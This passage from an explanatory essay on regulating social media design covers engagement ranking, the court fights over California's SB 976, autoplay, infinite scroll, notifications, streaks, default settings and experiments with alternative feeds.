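|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat video | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
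| Political argument | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The cat video ranks higher, and nothing in the formula refers to cats or politics, which supports Davila's description. But if an engineer raises the weight on comments from 2 to 20, the cat video scores 3.1 and the political argument 4.7. The engineer hasn't read either post, but the feed now favours the kind of post that people argue about. A company that chose its weights to encourage debate would have a stronger claim to be expressing something than one that only wanted more viewing time. Davila held that choosing to maximise engagement is not in itself an expressive message, but he noted that more evidence could change the result.

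EPIC (2026) and a group of scholars had urged this outcome, arguing that profiling users' behaviour isn't expression. Clay Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, disagrees. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests*, he considers the order a blow both to the platforms' rights and to minors who want an efficient way to find lawful posts they enjoy.

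The rights of those minors may be the harder problem for California. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief in the appeal with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Mackey (2026) explains in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that they object to requiring a parent's permission before a platform can recommend other people's speech to teenagers. Davila answered that minors can still search for anything. But searching is a poor substitute for recommendations when teenagers don't know what to look for, such as music they have never heard of. Still, the law lets them see posts from creators they follow, and a parent can restore the full feed.

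Because Davila found no expression in the feeds, he did not have to decide whether California's evidence of harm justified restricting them. A higher court that disagreed with him would have to decide that. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused to block the feed rule during the appeal. In September the companies asked the appeals court to block it, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

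Under *Anderson*, a feed that counts as the company's own speech loses Section 230 protection but should gain First Amendment protection. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* points out that Davila's order puts this trade-off in doubt. One court could hold a company liable for its feed because the feed is its own speech, while another lets a state restrict the same feed because it isn't speech. The companies would reasonably object to losing both ways. If the feed only reproduces other people's posts, that seems to strengthen the case for Section 230 protection.

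Meta is now using both defences against a newer California law, AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16 from January 2027. It sued on 4 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*), arguing that each ban violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230. If a court agreed about autoplay, even one of the clearest design rules would be in doubt, at least when a state imposes it. Congress could deal with the Section 230 problem by passing a federal rule, but it couldn't override the First Amendment.

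Other appeals in 2026 have also gone mostly in the states' favour. In March the Ninth Circuit lifted much of an order blocking California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a broader law on services that children use. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports that NetChoice had failed to show it would probably win its case against the requirement to estimate users' ages. NetChoice had challenged the law on its face, meaning in all its applications at once. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) stresses how much evidence courts now demand for such a challenge. Losing one doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional, because a company can still sue over its own service, as Meta did.

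In June the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of Ohio's law on minors' use of social media. Masnick criticised the judges for filling the opening pages of the ruling with frightening stories and ignoring evidence that the issue is more complicated. The law mainly requires parental consent for an account, so the ruling is less directly relevant to rules about platform features.

### Whether limiting engagement limits speech

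Bambauer thinks the distinction between design and content is mistaken. She argues that a feed is engaging because it finds posts people want to see, so a law against too much engagement restricts speech because people like it too much. She points to an experiment in which Meta gave several thousand Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. They used the apps less and spent much more time on TikTok and YouTube. She also argues that people have a right to receive speech, and that with so much of it online they may need a personalised feed to exercise that right.

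Courts have protected plenty of other speech that holds people's attention, including violent video games and nude dancing. They have also been reluctant to treat publications as defective products. Bambauer cites a case in which readers of a mushroom guide became gravely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked, and the court would not let them sue the publisher under product liability law.

Bambauer is right that nobody would scroll through an endless feed of blank pages, but both the posts and the feature can contribute to the result, and an experiment can separate their effects. A company could show two groups the same videos in the same order but make one group tap to start each video. Any difference in viewing time would then come from autoplay. The Meta experiment changed which posts people saw, so it is good evidence about ranking but very little evidence about autoplay or notifications.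 Her objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on ranking for engagement than against a ban on autoplay.

She also argues that even a content-neutral law must address a real harm, and that research on social media and mental health is too mixed to prove one. She accepts that some future technology could overpower people's judgement enough to weaken their interest in receiving speech, but doesn't think endless scrolling comes close. Allcott and colleagues found that people will pay for limits on their own apps, which suggests that people sometimes watch things they don't want to. That supports an optional control more than it supports a ban for adults.

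Another proposal, which many people support, is to hold platforms responsible for what they choose to amplify but not for what users post. Daphne Keller, who was associate general counsel at Google until 2015, argues in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) that this brings back the problems of content rules. A private company may decline to spread a lawful post, but a government that orders it to do so is restricting speech. In a case about sexually explicit cable channels, the Supreme Court held that a law burdening speech because of its content gets the same strict scrutiny as a law banning that speech.

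Keller then questions what a rule against amplifying illegal posts would achieve. If platforms can recognise such posts reliably, the law might as well require platforms to delete them. If they can't, they will protect themselves by showing lawful posts to fewer people too. These mistakes are hard to notice, because users can see when a post is deleted but not when its reach is reduced. A duty to reduce sad videos would have the same weakness, and would be harder to defend because the videos are lawful.

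Keller is more hopeful about neutral rules. She thinks a "circuit breaker" that slows the spread of any post once it reaches a numerical threshold might survive in court, though an outright ban on amplification would be especially vulnerable. She prefers to give users control over how platforms use their data, for instance by letting them keep their late-night clicks from influencing the feed. Speakers who lost an audience this way would have little reason to complain, since their listeners had chosen not to hear them. Keller also doubts that advertising and ranking explain as much as people assume. False rumours spread on WhatsApp, which at the time had neither, just as they once spread in chain emails. That is a reason to consider limits on resharing even where no software ranks the posts.

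Iyer maintains that his proposals are content-neutral. His cap on how much an account can post applies equally to a charity and a propagandist, and an inspector can check compliance just by counting posts. Removing the reward for engagement would disadvantage outraged posts more than recipes, but an uneven effect doesn't by itself make a law content-based. The law's purpose could still cause problems, because Iyer used inflammatory posts about a war to explain why his measures are needed. A legislature that adopted them would have a stronger legal defense if it could show harms that don't depend on anyone's message, such as a few accounts crowding out everyone else.

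Burke, Lee and King would draw the line between a platform's interface and its ranking of content. They wrote about the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as compulsive use when designing features for minors. The Senate passed it together with a privacy bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year. The bill counted personalised recommendation systems as design features, and critics feared that platforms would suppress lawful posts to avoid liability. Burke and colleagues, one of whom held a policy fellowship at Meta, proposed deleting the reference to these systems.

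The bill would then have covered features such as infinite scroll. After 15 videos, a platform might ask users whether they want to continue, and those who said yes could still watch every video. This is a sensible line for a legislature that wants to stay as far as possible from judging posts. But it gives up any control over ranking, and courts haven't followed it closely. Under SB 976, California may for now restrict personalised feeds, although Burke and colleagues would leave them alone. It may not make platforms hide like counts, even though these look like part of the interface.

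### A different test in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects freedom of expression, but it lets governments restrict expression by law if the restriction serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. European judges don't start by asking whether a rule is content-neutral. They weigh freedom of expression against other interests, including children's welfare and privacy. The EU's Digital Services Act can therefore put design and content under the same duty, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, whether these come from a recommender system or from illegal posts.

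The distinction between design and content still affects whether a rule survives in court. A required pause in the feed leaves every post available, so a government can defend it as proportionate more easily than an order to suppress a subject. A duty to show teenagers fewer sad videos might also hide posts by people who have recovered from depression and want to help others. A European court could weigh that loss against the protection the duty offers, whereas an American court would probably strike the duty down because it singles out a subject.

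## Rules for the interface: scrolling, autoplay, notifications and defaults

Lawmakers and courts have concentrated on a few features, but a platform has many other parts that a design rule could cover. *Underexplored Ways to Regulate Social Media* (Lubin, Mayberry and colleagues, 2024) divides a platform into seven systems, and the design of each affects what people can do and how much effort it takes. Until then, American rules had mostly dealt with advertising, data storage and what users post. Lubin and colleagues thought regulators had neglected account creation, the interface and recommender systems, though laws such as California's SB 976 have since begun to cover them.

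The table lists their seven systems alongside the design code that Iyer helped write at the Neely Center. The examples in the middle column are illustrations.

| Part of the platform | What a design rule could require | Related measure in the Neely code |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | Stronger proof that an account is genuine | Child settings that follow from the type of phone |
| Producing posts | A daily limit on posts | Limits on very active accounts |
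| Recommending posts | Ranking by more than engagement | Ranking for quality, and following what users say they want |
| Displaying posts | No autoplay | Less infinite scroll and autoplay for children |
| Targeting advertisements | No profiling of minors | None that Iyer mentions |
| Private messages | No messages from strangers by default | More private default settings |
| Storing data | Deletion after a fixed period | None that Iyer mentions |

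### The Neely code

The code's nine recommendations range from ranking and posting limits to default settings and the protection of children. Iyer told Hendrix that many of them came from measures he had seen work at Meta during elections and other crises, and that people outside the company often asked why it ever turned such measures off.

The code relies on the phone to protect children without checking everyone's age. When a parent buys a phone for a child, the phone sends apps a signal that a child is using it, and the apps switch to safer settings. The apps need no other information about the child, and nothing changes for adults. Iyer prefers this to estimating ages, which he admits will sometimes treat adults as children and children as adults. However, a child who inherits a parent's old phone gets no protection unless somebody changes its settings.

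The code also asks companies to publish the results of their product experiments. This recommendation applies across a platform and might do the most to improve the other recommendations, because companies already know a good deal about what their features do. Minnesota has passed a similar law. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute, which is partly a Neely Center project, the law will require platforms to disclose the results of user experiments, how much time people spend on them, and how often they receive notifications.

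The Neely Center calls the code a minimum that a broad group can accept, and takes no position on whether governments should impose it or companies should adopt it voluntarily. The first signers included academics, the Center for Humane Technology, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and people who had worked at Twitter, Facebook and Google. Few free speech groups had signed by the time of Iyer's interview, though many had commented on drafts. The signatures show that people who want reform can agree on a list, but not that the measures work. A legislator who adopted the list would still have to write a test for each item.

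Iyer credits an earlier code, the United Kingdom's rules on services that children use, with making infinite scroll and autoplay less prominent in many products for children, but gives no figures. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that such codes grew out of concern about children's privacy. They do not necessarily aim to address overuse, so a country that has one may still need separate rules for scrolling or autoplay.

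### Infinite scroll and prompts to stop

Infinite scroll works because people tend to carry on with what they are doing until something interrupts them. A government could ban the feature, require companies to turn it off by default, or give users a right to switch it off. It could also require the feed to pause or close after a set number of minutes.

A ban on infinite scroll would have the most direct effect, but the evidence for one is limited. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people were 21% less distracted when researchers disabled attention-capturing features such as infinite scroll. If the researchers disabled several features together, the result can't show how much infinite scroll contributed. The paper also cites a study in which people had to interact with each post before scrolling to the next. They paid more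 attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating.

Researchers have studied prompts more closely. Meinhardt and colleagues recruited 104 people for a week and installed an Android app that monitored their scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of scrolling, the app randomly did one of three things:

1. It showed a pop-up suggesting a break.
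2. It made the screen gradually harder to see, for up to 3 minutes 31 seconds.
3. It made the phone vibrate more and more strongly over the same period.

The pop-up got people to stop soonest. But if they didn't stop straight away, their opinion of it fell quickly, while their ratings of the fading screen held steady as the fading increased. Impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, perhaps because they needed a clear signal. People with low impulsivity found the prompts about equally effective.

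Every long session in the experiment triggered one of the three prompts, so the researchers couldn't compare them with no prompt. The results therefore help a regulator choose between prompts, but not decide whether to require one. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) has the same limitation, because its 72 participants saw a reminder modelled on TikTok's and Instagram's whenever they had scrolled for 15 minutes. They could dismiss it by tapping "okay". Meinhardt and colleagues report that sleepy users were more likely to accept such prompts but less likely to act on them, which weakens the case for relying on reminders to protect teenagers' sleep.

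Users can't ignore a hard time cap, but it can make them feel controlled. Studies that Meinhardt and colleagues review found that lockouts reduce screen time, yet people often abandon them for this reason. A legal cap would be harder to abandon, though users could still move to another app. Tools that block distractions helped people with low self-control focus at work but stressed those with high self-control. A cap that applied to everyone would therefore burden many people who have no problem with scrolling.

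A company could comply with most of these rules and lose hardly any viewing time. If the law required pages that end, the company could put a "more" button where the user's thumb already rests. If the law required a pause but left the timing open, the company could pause the feed after an hour, when most people have already left. A rule would have to specify when the pause comes, how long it lasts and what the user must do to continue. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that Article 29 of the proposed Act would prohibit any conduct that undermines compliance with the Act's digital rules, including through interface design. Such a general ban would cover tricks nobody has thought of yet, but companies would find it harder to predict what it forbids.

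### Autoplay

On Netflix, a button for the next episode appears as the credits approach, and the episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. This makes watching the default, so viewers must act to stop rather than to continue. Vodlix, which sells software to streaming services, explains the benefit to those services in *Autoplay Next Episode for Streaming Platforms*. When an episode ends at a menu, viewers have to make a decision, and "many notice the time and go to bed."

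*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use* (2024) describes a test of this effect on 76 American adults in the summer of 2023. Researchers randomly assigned half to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, while the other half kept it on. A browser extension checked the setting. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared viewing during the trial with viewing in the previous six months.

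| | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 17.6 minutes less |
| Gap between episodes within a session | 24.4 seconds more |
| Time between sessions | No significant change |

The 21-minute figure for daily viewing is the difference between the groups. Both groups watched more during the trial than before it, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. Sessions had averaged about 56 minutes before the trial. They stayed about the same length in the group that kept autoplay and became shorter in the group that turned it off, so autoplay seems to account for a substantial part of a typical evening's viewing.

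Some of that viewing may have been episodes playing while participants slept. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and with autoplay on, a new episode can start after the viewer has nodded off. Netflix's records don't show whether anyone was awake. The researchers also didn't record what people did with the time they saved. In the experiment with chronological feeds that Bambauer cites, people who used Facebook and Instagram less spent much more time on other apps.

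The experiment is still better evidence about a single interface feature than most of the studies on scrolling. Both groups could watch the same programmes, so the difference came from the feature. But Netflix doesn't carry its users' posts, and participants spent 86% of their viewing time on series, where one episode leads naturally to the next. YouTube's autoplay works similarly, though its next video may be unrelated to the last.

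On TikTok, the user swipes and the next video starts. A law that banned videos from starting "without action by the user" might change YouTube but not TikTok, because a company could argue that the swipe is an action. Bills in Congress have proposed banning autoplay on social media or for children, and their effect on short videos would depend on how they defined autoplay. A company could also evade a ban by joining several clips into one long video.

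### Notifications, streaks and like counts

Turning autoplay off shortened people's Netflix sessions but didn't lengthen the time between them. Platforms have other features to bring people back. The Netflix results therefore offer little support for rules on those features, which need their own experiments.

A push notification appears on a phone even when the app is closed. Some notifications matter, such as a message from a friend, but many don't, such as news that somebody liked a stranger's photo. People often can't tell which kind they have received until they look, and once they open the app, they also see the feed. The company decides which events trigger an alert and when to send it, so it can use alerts to bring back users who are visiting less often.

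A rule could ban notifications at night or limit their number. It could also require companies to deliver them in batches, perhaps at noon and six in the evening, so that a user with ten notifications still sees them all but is interrupted only twice. Messages from one person to another probably need an exemption, since a parent may be trying to reach a child. But a company could exploit that exemption by presenting an ordinary alert as a message, for instance by writing "Anna is waiting for your reply" when Anna has only posted a photo. The company could also move alerts to email, or release everything it held back overnight as soon as the ban ends.

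Minnesota's figures should at least show how many notifications people receive, though not how many of them people want. A company could find out by giving randomly chosen users batched alerts for a month, measuring their visits and sleep, and then asking whether they would keep the batched alerts or return to the usual ones.

A streak counts how many days in a row two people have sent each other something. If either misses a day, the count goes back to zero. Two friends who miss a day after reaching 200 lose a 200-day record, whereas on the second day they would have lost only one day. Many people dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so the pressure to continue grows every day, even if the messages get no more interesting.

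A streak is also shared, so a teenager who stops ends her friend's streak too. This is a small version of the trap that keeps students on an app because their friends use it. A right to switch streaks off would help little, because using it would let the friend down. A rule might do better to require a pause that lets both keep their count over a holiday, or to have streaks off by default for minors. A company could comply with a ban on counting days and still show a flame that grows each day, so the rule would have to cover any reward that disappears when someone stays away.

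Like counts appeal to people's wish for approval, make it easy for them to compare themselves with others, and give them a reason to return soon after posting. The most direct evidence for a rule is Instagram's own test of hiding the counts. Users compared themselves with others less negatively, but the company's internal slides reported no change in their overall well-being. An option to hide the counts protects a user only partly. If a teenager hides hers while her classmates leave theirs visible, they may assume that hers are low. Hiding the counts for everyone would avoid this, but that is close to the rule that the Ninth Circuit found unconstitutional. A platform could also obey such a rule and still encourage users to compete by showing the names of everyone who liked a post, or a badge for popular posts.

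### Defaults and optional settings

If users only have a right to switch features off, most features can continue as before, because few people may use that right. Netflix has let users disable autoplay since 2020. But at the time of the experiment, the setting was available only in the browser version, and 92% of the participants said they watched on a smart television. Earlier research suggests that many users don't know the setting exists.

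The experiment gives some idea of how much a default matters. The researchers accepted only people who had never turned autoplay off, yet 62% of them disagreed beforehand with a statement about liking content to play automatically. Trying Netflix without autoplay for a short period led about a third to plan a change they had never made when it was optional. About half planned to turn autoplay back on, and 13% were undecided. The researchers did not check whether people carried out their plans.

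A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Take 1,000 viewers, and assume that each saves 21 minutes a day without autoplay.

| Rule | Assumed number without autoplay | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Right to switch off | 50 | 1,050 |
| Off by default | 500 | 10,500 |

The 500 follows from what people in the experiment planned, but the 50 is made up. The calculation also assumes that people who leave autoplay off would save as much as everyone else. They might save less if the people who watch the most are the ones who turn it back on.

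Some people turned autoplay back on for convenience, including one who didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote. Another liked "putting things back like they were". A changed default would probably work better for this second person after a while, because they would be used to having autoplay off.

An expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wants better designs to be the default for all users, along with enforceable choices. The group mainly discusses ranking, but the same approach would suit autoplay. It would be off by default, and people who like it could turn it on with one tap. The company would lose some viewing time, so it would have an incentive to keep asking users to turn autoplay back on. A rule on defaults would therefore have to limit how often a company may ask, and require that turning a feature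 off be as easy as turning it on.

Companies could instead require users to choose when they open an account, with neither option preselected. People are probably more willing to use a control when they get guidance, as participants did from the surveys in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. But someone opening a first account has little idea how the feature will affect them, so a prompt after a few weeks might work better. When a feature also affects friends, as streaks do, turning it off by default for everyone has a further advantage, because nobody has to be the first to switch it off.

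### The dispute over "addictive"

Lawmakers and plaintiffs often call these features addictive. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to the word. In a statement on the Digital Fairness Act, ITIF (2026) said that social media addiction is not a recognised or diagnosable disorder and that there is no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It accused the European Commission of confusing addiction with attention and engagement. It also asked why books and television would not count as addictive too, if the test is whether something leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

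ITIF has a good case on the diagnosis. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. Doctors who diagnose gaming disorder look for serious impairment, usually over at least a year. Neither the Netflix experiment nor the week-long study of prompts could show impairment of that kind. A legislator who says autoplay causes addiction goes beyond what these experiments found.

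But a safety rule can be based on injuries, without a diagnosis of a disorder. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed its table saw rule because people were losing fingers. For a feed, the equivalent injury might be an hour of lost sleep, or time that people spend against their own wishes. In Hendrix's interview, Iyer makes a similar argument that companies should undo design decisions that lead to more bullying, whether or not those decisions caused the wider mental health crisis. He also says that children sleep less because platforms are built to maximise the time they spend, and calls the link between sleep and mental health uncontroversial.

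The evidence of lost sleep and unwanted use is mixed but real. People gave up money for a tool to limit their own apps, which is hard to explain if they were content with their use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds mixed research on young people's overall well-being but clearer evidence that social media displaces sleep. Adolescents often report using it late at night and losing track of time. The institute infers that feeds built for engagement contribute to the lost sleep. This is plausible, but teenagers' accounts can't show how much of the loss any one feature causes.

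The Netflix participants' answers are more of a problem for supporters of a rule. Before the trial, 95% felt in control of how long they watched, and 84% thought the amount was reasonable. The researchers suggest that people may not notice what autoplay does to them. That could be true, since autoplay removes the moment when they would check the time, but the same argument would let a regulator overrule almost anyone who claims to be happy. However, the researchers had excluded everyone who had already turned autoplay off, which probably removed the people who disliked it most.

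The comparison with books and television is harder to answer than it looks, because Netflix is television. If extra viewing were enough to make something addictive, a well-written series would be addictive too. One answer is to compare the same series with and without autoplay, as the Netflix researchers did, and then ask whether people wanted the extra time. Autoplay plainly adds viewing, but it is less clear whether people wanted that viewing, since about half of those who tried going without autoplay planned to turn it back on.

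According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the European Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. But the Act also covers subscriptions, influencer marketing and personalised prices, so this total is a poor guide to the harm caused by autoplay or scrolling.

ITIF also fears arbitrary enforcement, a risk that depends more on the wording of a law than on the science. An official has a lot of discretion when deciding whether a feature causes "compulsive" use, but almost none when checking whether autoplay is off when a new user opens the app. California's SB 976 has the word "addiction" in its title, but its limit on notifications would depend on the time of day, so officials could enforce it without determining whether a teenager is addicted.

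## Rules for ranking, reach and contact

Turning off autoplay doesn't change which posts people see. That depends mainly on the score that the recommender system gives each post, as in the earlier example of the cat video. With likes, comments and shares, the formula is:

score = (weight for likes × chance of a like) + (weight for comments × chance of a comment) + (weight for shares × chance of a share)

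Real systems use more terms. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The example below uses three, with invented probabilities.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
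|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.110 | 1.39 |

Post A narrowly ranks first if likes, comments and shares count equally. If the company instead counts a comment as 15 likes and a share as 30, post B scores more than three times as high as A, even though the weights don't refer to any topic.

A rule on ranking changes the formula a platform uses to order posts, or the information that goes into it. Rules on reach and contact limit how far a post can travel and who can contact whom, regardless of the formula. In 2024 the Minnesota Legislature considered imposing most of these rules at once through *HF 4400*. The bill took several provisions from the Neely code, according to USC Marshall's *Neely Center Efforts Turn Design Codes into Policy*.

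| Rule | What the platform needs | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Feed without profiling | The list of accounts a user follows | Post more often to stay near the top |
| Ranking by stated preferences | Survey answers, and predictions for users who don't answer | Word the questions so that the answers favour engaging posts |
| Ranking for approval across groups | An estimate of which users usually disagree | Run fake accounts that pose as the other side |
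| Limit on forwarding | A counter attached to each message | Copy the text into a new message |
| Daily limit per account | A count of posts, messages and reactions | Run many accounts |
| Limit on contact from strangers | A record of who is connected to whom | Befriend one of the target's friends |

### Feeds without profiling

The simplest feed without profiling shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers tested this chronological feed for three months among 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). They gave it to a random group and left the others with their usual feed.

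This is the experiment Bambauer cites, in which people used both apps less and other apps more. Use of TikTok rose by 36% and of YouTube by 20%, according to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw uncivil content fall by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility towards the other party (affective polarization) changed significantly.

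The comparison is flawed because the control group's feed contained less misinformation than usual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its usual feed during the experiment to slow false claims of election fraud. In separate data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around that time.

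In the original study, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one, or about 69% higher in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, and the drop lasted throughout the experiment, that 69% would have been roughly 29% without them. The correction is probably smaller, because the changes covered only part of the period and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Outsiders still don't know when Meta made most of the changes or what each one did.

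A more recent experiment avoided this dependence on the company. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

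Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Neither change affected polarization or which party people supported.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The algorithm showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found, so they continued to see those accounts' posts.

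The effects on opinion were small, about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The researchers note in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that people have had such feeds for years, not just the seven weeks of the study. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from everyone else in ways the survey did not measure. Even so, the result suggests that a right to switch off profiling would do little for existing users, and that the feed a new user starts with may matter more.

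The Harvard Ash Center objects that a chronological feed also favours anyone who posts constantly. If a friend posts once a day and a campaign page posts 50 times, the campaign page fills 50 of the 51 places in the feed. A rule against profiling would therefore work better with a limit on posting. A company could also obey the rule against profiling by showing everyone the most popular posts on the whole platform, which uses no personal data but still ranks for engagement.

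### Ranking by what users say they want

People react to things they would rather not have seen. Milli and colleagues measured this among 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's usual feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The tweets from the usual feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or to the reader's own side, by 0.24. Participants wanted tweets from the usual feed slightly more overall (0.06), but its political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that this feed kept people on the service longer than a chronological one, so time spent was a poor guide to what people wanted to read about politics.

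The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each reader most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets by the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this bias, but someone has to judge which tweets are hostile.

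Nobody used the third feed. It drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so the study can't show how people would behave if a whole platform worked this way.

A platform can't ask about every post, so it would survey some users and predict everyone else's answers. HF 4400 would have required platforms to let users mark a post as high or low quality, or as wanted or unwanted, in no more than two clicks. The bill also excluded time spent, comments and reshares from its definition of "expressed preferences". Without that exclusion, a company could have called its existing formula a measure of what users want. To guard against organised groups marking their opponents' posts as low quality, the bill directed platforms to look for approval from "a varied set of account holders", meaning people with different behaviour and histories.

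### Rewarding approval across groups

Bridging means looking for approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose two groups of equal size rate two posts. Post C gets approval from 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, while post D gets 45% and 40%. Ranking by average approval puts C first, at 45% to 42.5%, but ranking by the lower of each post's two figures puts D first, at 40% to 10%.

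Bridging requires the platform to know which users belong to which group. The platform would usually infer this from their past behaviour, so bridging conflicts with a ban on profiling. It can also rank a minority's accurate complaint low if the majority doesn't want to hear it.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed the participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, while a control group kept its usual feeds. Averaged over all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues equate this with undoing about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. The effect on the study's polarization index was only 0.027 standard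 deviations.

The changes had little effect on how long participants used the platforms. They spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. However, they reported slightly worse experiences, and the study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

The ranking closest to bridging, which favoured political posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value, had no significant effect on polarization by itself. A platform could use real ratings from both sides, so this was an imperfect test. The two rankings that did have a significant effect were:

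- one that moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down;
- one that added posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

Adding news also made people's experiences worse and didn't make them better informed. All the results come from desktop computers, although most people use these platforms on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed, because politicians and publishers would adjust what they post. They might, but they might also learn to write posts that the software classifies as compassionate even though they aren't.

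*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect from a narrower change on X. For a week in the summer of 2024, the researchers moved some political posts down the feeds of some of their 1,256 participants. A language model picked posts that showed at least four of eight warning signs, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. These participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to 4.1. In a parallel experiment, other participants saw more of these posts, and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees.

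Participants who saw fewer of the posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling. But when the researchers asked about the week as a whole, they found no significant difference, so the emotional effect was probably short-lived. The experiment detected no change in time spent or in how often people liked and shared posts.

Another experiment gave less weight to politically extreme users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that people got a more accurate idea of how others talk about politics without enjoying the platform any less.

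These experiments show that a different ranking can reduce hostility a little without driving users away. They give less support to a design rule, because most of the rankings relied on software that classified posts by their content or author. A law that ordered platforms to demote outrage would be close to a content rule.

### Slowing posts down instead of removing them

The proposed building code for platforms came partly from research on Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation during the pandemic. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used data from the year before November 2020, when the removals began, to project the number of posts and reactions up to February 2022.

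Facebook removed nearly a third of the antivaccine pages and groups in the sample. Posts fell to 51% below the projection on antivaccine pages and 68% below it in antivaccine groups. But reactions, comments and shares were 33% above the projection in the groups and did not fall significantly on the pages.

Broniatowski and colleagues explain this by the way Facebook fits together:

1. Pages link to one another, so people who lose one page can find the next.
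2. Pages can run groups, in which any member can post the same material again.
3. Posts that get many reactions rise in users' feeds, where more people see them.

If Facebook deletes a page, its followers may come across the same video in a group that another page runs, and their comments then spread it to other people's feeds. A simulation matched the data best under the assumption that removals had moved demand for the content elsewhere.

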